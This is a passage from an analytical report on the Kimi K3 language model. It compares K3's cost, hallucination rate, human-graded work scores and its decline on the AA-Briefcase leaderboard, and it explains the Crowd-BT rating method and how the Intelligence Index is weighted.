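The cost of rereading over many turns is a likely explanation for the change. But if task length alone were enough to cause it, K3 should be more expensive relative to every rival on AA-Briefcase. Its cost rose relative to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly changed relative to Fable 5. Sugiura and colleagues measured $0.253 per exam question for K3 and $0.555 for Fable 5, with each question answered in a single step. K3 cost 46 percent as much as Fable 5 on those questions and 47 percent as much on AA-Briefcase, where it averaged 83 turns.

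| Rival | Rival's turns on AA-Briefcase | K3's cost relative to rival, shorter tasks | K3's cost relative to rival, AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 46% (exam questions) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 52% (Intelligence Index) | 128% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 90% (Intelligence Index) | over 100% |

The ranking changed only against the two models that needed far fewer turns than K3. Since rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, a simple estimate of relative cost is

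(K3's turns / rival's turns)² × (K3's token price / rival's token price).

For Opus 4.8, this estimate gives (83/55)² × 0.6, or about 137 percent, compared with the actual 128 percent. For Fable 5, it gives (83/67)² × 0.3, or about 46 percent, if the ratio of its output price to K3's also holds for its other prices. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate ignores differences in how much each model writes. The match still supports a narrower explanation, that long tasks make K3 relatively expensive when a rival can finish them in many fewer turns.

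Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3 cost only $2.03 per task on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, even though such searches can take many steps. That is half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and about a tenth as much as the Claude models. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 compressed its record of the task whenever it reached 300,000 tokens, which limits the cost of rereading it.

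The same limit might have made K3 cheaper than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase. Judging by its cost, K3 appears to add 6,000 tokens per turn. If it compressed its record to 20,000 tokens once it reached 300,000, it would read about 11 million tokens over 83 turns instead of 20 million. Its cost would fall from $10.57 to roughly $7.80, slightly below Opus 4.8's $8.26. Opus 4.8 would save little from the same limit, because its average run would barely reach it. The estimate assumes that K3 works just as well from a summary. That seems to have been true on BrowseComp, where K3 scored 91.2 percent with compression and 90.4 without, but losing earlier reasoning could do more harm when K3 is building a financial model over dozens of steps.

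### Hallucination

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on subjects such as business, law and health, which models must answer without tools. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those where it admits that it doesn't know.

K3's rate was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for K2.6, as Artificial Analysis reported in July. K3 also answered more questions correctly, 46 percent compared with 33. Together, the two figures give these results per 100 questions:

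| Result | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 33 | 46 |
| False answer | 26 | 28 |
| No answer, or only a partial one | 41 | 26 |

K3 gave almost the same number of false answers as K2.6. The rate rose mainly because K3 answered more questions correctly and declined fewer. It was still below the 64.6 percent that *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports for Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model. The same article gives 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which more often declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

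In a business document, this matters most when information is missing from the source files. If a market report needs a competitor's sales figure that no file contains, K3 may supply one from memory. K3 is more likely than K2.6 to get the figure right, but also more likely to supply one when it should have left a blank. An invented figure is harder for a manager to notice than a blank because it looks like the other figures in the table.

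The test probably overstates the risk when the model can look up the facts. On the Japanese exams, K3's score rose from 79.9 to 91.0 percent when Sugiura and colleagues gave it a terminal and web access, while Fable 5's rose only from 95.8 to 96.4. K3 can evidently make up for much of what it doesn't know by looking things up. AA-Briefcase blocks the web, so an agent there can't look up a fact that is missing from the files. A company using K3 has good reason to allow web research and to require a source for every outside figure.

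K3's low score on the Harvey legal test is weaker evidence that it makes things up than it looks. K3 completed 5.3 percent of tasks under strict scoring, which requires every criterion to be met, but it met 94.6 percent of the individual criteria. If each task had 50 independent criteria, which is a guess, a model that met criteria at that rate would complete only about 6 percent of tasks even if it never made anything up.

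### Work graded by people

The best-known test of paid work with human graders is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety created with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. A model's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

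The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results of 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. It does not list K3. A score for K3 would be only a rough guide to its office work, because many of the test's projects involve 3D design, architecture, video or audio.

The same study helps in judging the AI graders on AA-Briefcase. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and set its threshold using human grades of earlier models. The judge then passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects and 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. It missed problems that a client would find by opening the file in the right program. For one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image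 generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

Yet the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If AA-Briefcase's judges behave similarly, K3's rank is more trustworthy than any estimate of how much of its work a client would accept. AA-Briefcase's written checks probably leave less room for generous grading, since they test for specific facts.

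People have judged K3's work on WebDev Arena, where they vote between two models' websites without knowing which model made which. Neurohive reports scores of 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5, so K3 should win about 56 of 100 votes against Fable 5. This is surprising given K3's weak presentation score on AA-Briefcase. K3 may be better at designing web pages than slides and reports, or human voters may prefer different things than AI judges do. Nobody has published human ratings of K3's AA-Briefcase files, so either explanation could be right.

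Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which is closer to an ordinary office job. Its staff judge the models by the standards they expect of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65 percent. A second round in November tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

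All four models named here came out after K3. If they couldn't meet the standard in the autumn, K3 very probably couldn't have met it in July, even though it ranked near the top of AA-Briefcase.

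## Evidence from later leaderboards

K3 held second place on AA-Briefcase for one week. Artificial Analysis published K3's first score on 17 July 2026, and on 24 July the company's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved K3 down to fifth. By December, newer models filled the top of the leaderboard. K3's score had dropped from 1543 to 1496, probably because the scale had changed.

### From second place to outside the top 15

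The leaderboard lists each effort setting of a model separately, which makes K3's fall look steeper than it was. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 5 took the first three places, with 1720 points at max effort, 1693 at xhigh and 1606 at high. Fable 5 dropped to fourth and K3 to fifth. Among models ranked by their best setting, K3 was third.

Opus 5 also ended K3's tie for the lead in analysis. At max effort, Opus 5 had an analytical quality rating of 2016, while K3's had been 1754 three days earlier. At that gap, K3 should win about 18 of 100 comparisons with Opus 5 on analysis.

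Artificial Analysis reported that by 4 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led the benchmark, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That put K3 fifth at best, even with each model counted once. K3 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points in July, and GPT-6 Astra was about 85 points ahead of Sol, so K3 was probably about 40 points behind Astra.

On 3 December, the top 15 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard came from ten models. The table lists each model's best entry, along with K3's score from its Artificial Analysis model page.

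| Place in the list | Model | Elo | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | September |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | September |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | November |
| 7 | Muse Wonder Full | 1729 | October |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1697 | November |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | 1685 | November |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | October |
| 13 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1669 | September |
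| 14 | Muse Wonder | 1659 | October |
| 15 | Claude Opus 5 | 1653 | July |
| below 15 | Kimi K3 | 1496 | July |

K3 scored 157 points below fifteenth place. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the list, or seventh if each model is counted only once.

### Why K3's score drifted in July

K3's published score varied between 1543 and 1548 from 17 to 23 July. Other models' scores also changed, but they did not all move together. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 1501 to 1495 and then rose to 1505 between 21 and 24 July.

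A rating can change like this without any new work from the model, because it is estimated from a growing set of comparisons. For example, if K3 wins 46 of its first 100 comparisons against Fable 5, the implied deficit is 28 points. If the judges then compare the same files another 100 times and K3 wins 50, its total becomes 96 wins out of 200 and the deficit shrinks to 14 points.

Each model that joins the leaderboard adds new comparisons, which also affect the ratings of models that weren't in them. If GPT-5.6 Sol does better than expected against a new model, Sol's rating rises. K3's rating may then rise too, because its earlier wins over Sol now count for more.

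Scores can also drift because the scale is anchored to one model. Comparisons determine only the gaps between models, so GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at 1000. If new comparisons make it look five points stronger relative to the others, every other score falls by five. This can't fully explain the July changes, because K3 rose while GPT-5.6 Sol fell between 21 and 23 July.

Shifts of four or five points are too small to affect K3's rank. The much larger drop of 47 points by December followed several changes to the test.

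### New judges and a new way to fit the ratings

Artificial Analysis made the changes in September, in updates to the Intelligence Index. With version 4.2, on 4 September, it re-anchored the Elo scale and improved its sampling of comparisons to make ratings more stable when new models join. Re-anchoring alone would shift every score by the same amount, but a change in sampling can also alter the gaps between scores.

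Version 4.3.1 introduced the current panel of judges for the head-to-head comparisons. New judges may prefer different work, so ratings can change even if the deliverables do not. The judges for the pass-or-fail checks stayed the same, so K3's July pass rate of 51 percent is easier to compare with later results than its July Elo score.

With version 4.3.2, the benchmark became AA-Briefcase v1.1, which fits its ratings with a statistical model called Crowd-BT. Xi Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2013, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, to build rankings from the votes of many online workers, some more careful than others. "BT" stands for Bradley–Terry, an older model that gives each competitor i a strength s_i and sets its chance of beating competitor j at

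p = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

This is the Elo formula in different units. Crowd-BT adds a number η_k for the reliability of judge k, which is the probability that the judge's verdict agrees with the true preference. The chance that judge k picks i over j is then

η_k × p + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p).

The first term covers cases where i is better and the judge gets it right, and the second covers cases where j is better and the judge gets it wrong. A judge with η = 1 is always right, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With η = 0.5 the result is always one half, so the judge's votes carry no information and don't affect the ranking.

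If K3 won 66 of 100 comparisons against Opus 4.8 and the judges reversed a fifth of their verdicts at random, an ordinary fit would give a gap of about 115 points. Crowd-BT with η = 0.8 would correct K3's wins to about 77 and the gap to roughly 207 points. This correction works only for random mistakes. If a judge consistently favours one developer's style, Crowd-BT treats that preference as evidence of better work.

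In the original version, each judge has its own reliability parameter, η. Artificial Analysis instead fits reliability separately for each part of the score, using past judgments from AA-Briefcase. The synthetic matches made from pass-or-fail results don't need this correction, because their outcomes follow a fixed rule.

The company writes that scores shifted but "rank ordering is largely preserved". That statement covers only the move to Crowd-BT, not the new judges or the earlier re-anchoring. The few published scores are consistent with the statement. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Opus 5 on 4 September and in December, and Opus 5 was ahead of K3 in July and in December.

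### Comparing July scores with December scores

Opus 5 at max effort has a published score from both periods, so it helps to show whether K3's drop was unusual.

| | July | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1720 | 1653 | −67 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 1543 | 1496 | −47 |
| Gap | 177 | 157 | −20 |

Opus 5 lost more points than K3. A shift of the whole scale can't account for both drops, because it would have left the gap between them at 177 points. A compression of the scale fits better, since both models lost close to 9 percent of their distance from GPT-5.5's score if it also stood at about 1000 in July. Two models are a small sample, but this pattern makes it unlikely that K3's work got worse.

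The compression is odd because Crowd-BT should spread ratings apart when judges make random errors. Perhaps the new judges saw smaller differences between the files, or the new sampling and opponents brought the scores closer together. Too much changed within a few weeks to separate these effects.

Subtracting K3's July score from K3.1 Pro's December score gives a gap of 129 points (1672 − 1543). With both scores on the December scale, the gap is 176 points (1672 − 1496), so mixing the two scales understates the improvement by more than a quarter. It also lowers K3.1 Pro's expected wins against K3 from 73 in 100 to 68.

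Comparing ratings from different dates can also produce a false ranking. K3's 1496 is below GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 July rating of 1501, but Sol's rating has presumably changed as well, so this doesn't show that Sol has overtaken K3.

By coincidence, K3's page now shows 1543 as its score on a different test, GDPval-AA v2.1. That test also has a new scale, anchored to a DeepSeek model at 1600. K3 scored 1668 on the previous version on 17 July. A reader checking K3's July result could easily mistake this 1543 for the AA-Briefcase score.

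### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis now marks K3 as deprecated and suggests K3.1 Pro instead. This means it measures K3's speed and availability every 18 hours rather than every six. Customers can still use K3.

Moonshot regained some lost ground with K3.1 Pro, which scored 1672 points, 19 more than Opus 5, which had displaced K3 in July. The leaderboard gives a margin of error of about 10 points for each model, so this lead is probably more than noise in the judging, though a second attempt at the tasks could still reverse it. K3.1 Pro was closer to a tie with Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, the only other Chinese model in the top 15, which led it by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 139 points ahead of K3.1 Pro and should win about 69 of 100 comparisons with it.

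K3.1 Pro is also cheaper per token. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, an overview of Moonshot's models, lists a blended price of $1.54 per million tokens, compared with $2.31 for K3. The blend assumes 70 percent cached input, 20 percent new input and 10 percent output. The new price is exactly two thirds of the old one, which suggests that Moonshot cut all three prices by a third. If K3.1 Pro used as many tokens as K3 on AA-Briefcase, with the same share cached, a task would cost about $7.05 instead of $10.57. The actual cost could be quite different, because a better score may come from more turns or longer reasoning.

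The overview lists K3.1 Pro at 38.6 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, which isn't comparable with K3's 56.4 minutes on AA-Briefcase. A second version, K3.1 Pro High Speed, has the same Index score but takes 16.3 minutes. Much of the time per task apparently depends on how fast Moonshot runs the model, as it did with K3 in July.

### AA-Briefcase in the Intelligence Index

AA-Briefcase was not part of the Intelligence Index when K3 scored 57 on the index in July. Artificial Analysis added the benchmark in version 4.2, with a weight of 15 percent, and said it did so because the tasks are closer to real work and a private test set makes gaming harder. The same update dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had little room left to improve on it. The company had been planning a larger revision but released parts of it early because models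 were improving so quickly.

The larger revision, version 5.0, followed in October. It removed GDPval-AA and kept AA-Briefcase's weight at 15 percent, so AA-Briefcase now makes up three fifths of the Index's "Knowledge Work" category. No benchmark in the Index has a higher weight.

To combine an Elo score with percentages from other tests, Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

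limited to values between 0 and 1. K3.1 Pro's 1672 becomes 0.586, which is worth 8.8 points on the 100-point Index. Sonnet 5.5's 1811 is worth 9.8. A lead of 139 Elo points, which is large in head-to-head terms, thus adds only about one point to the Index.

The Index uses a model's Elo score from the day the company adds the model and doesn't update it afterwards. Raschka (2026), whose online gallery of language models includes Index scores, points out that the published Elo can keep changing. Recalculating a model's total from its current page may therefore give a different result. The difference is usually tiny, since ten Elo points change the total by less than a tenth of an Index point.

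Changes between versions of the Index matter far more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3* lists K3 at 44 under version 4.3.2, 13 points below its July score, and Fable 5.1 at 53. K3.1 Pro's 46 comes from version 5.0, a harder set of tests, so the two-point difference from K3's 44 probably understates the gain. K3 at low effort scored 30 under version 4.3.2 and 17 under version 5.0.

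K3's average cost per Index task also rose, from $0.94 in July to $2.00 under version 4.3.2. AA-Briefcase probably accounts for most of the $2.00. It contributed about $1.59 if the average uses the Index weights and K3's cost on the benchmark was still about $10.57 per task.

A model can still rank high on the Index without ranking high on AA-Briefcase. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the Index on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis, but on 3 December the top 15 entries on AA-Briefcase included K3.1 Pro and no OpenAI models.
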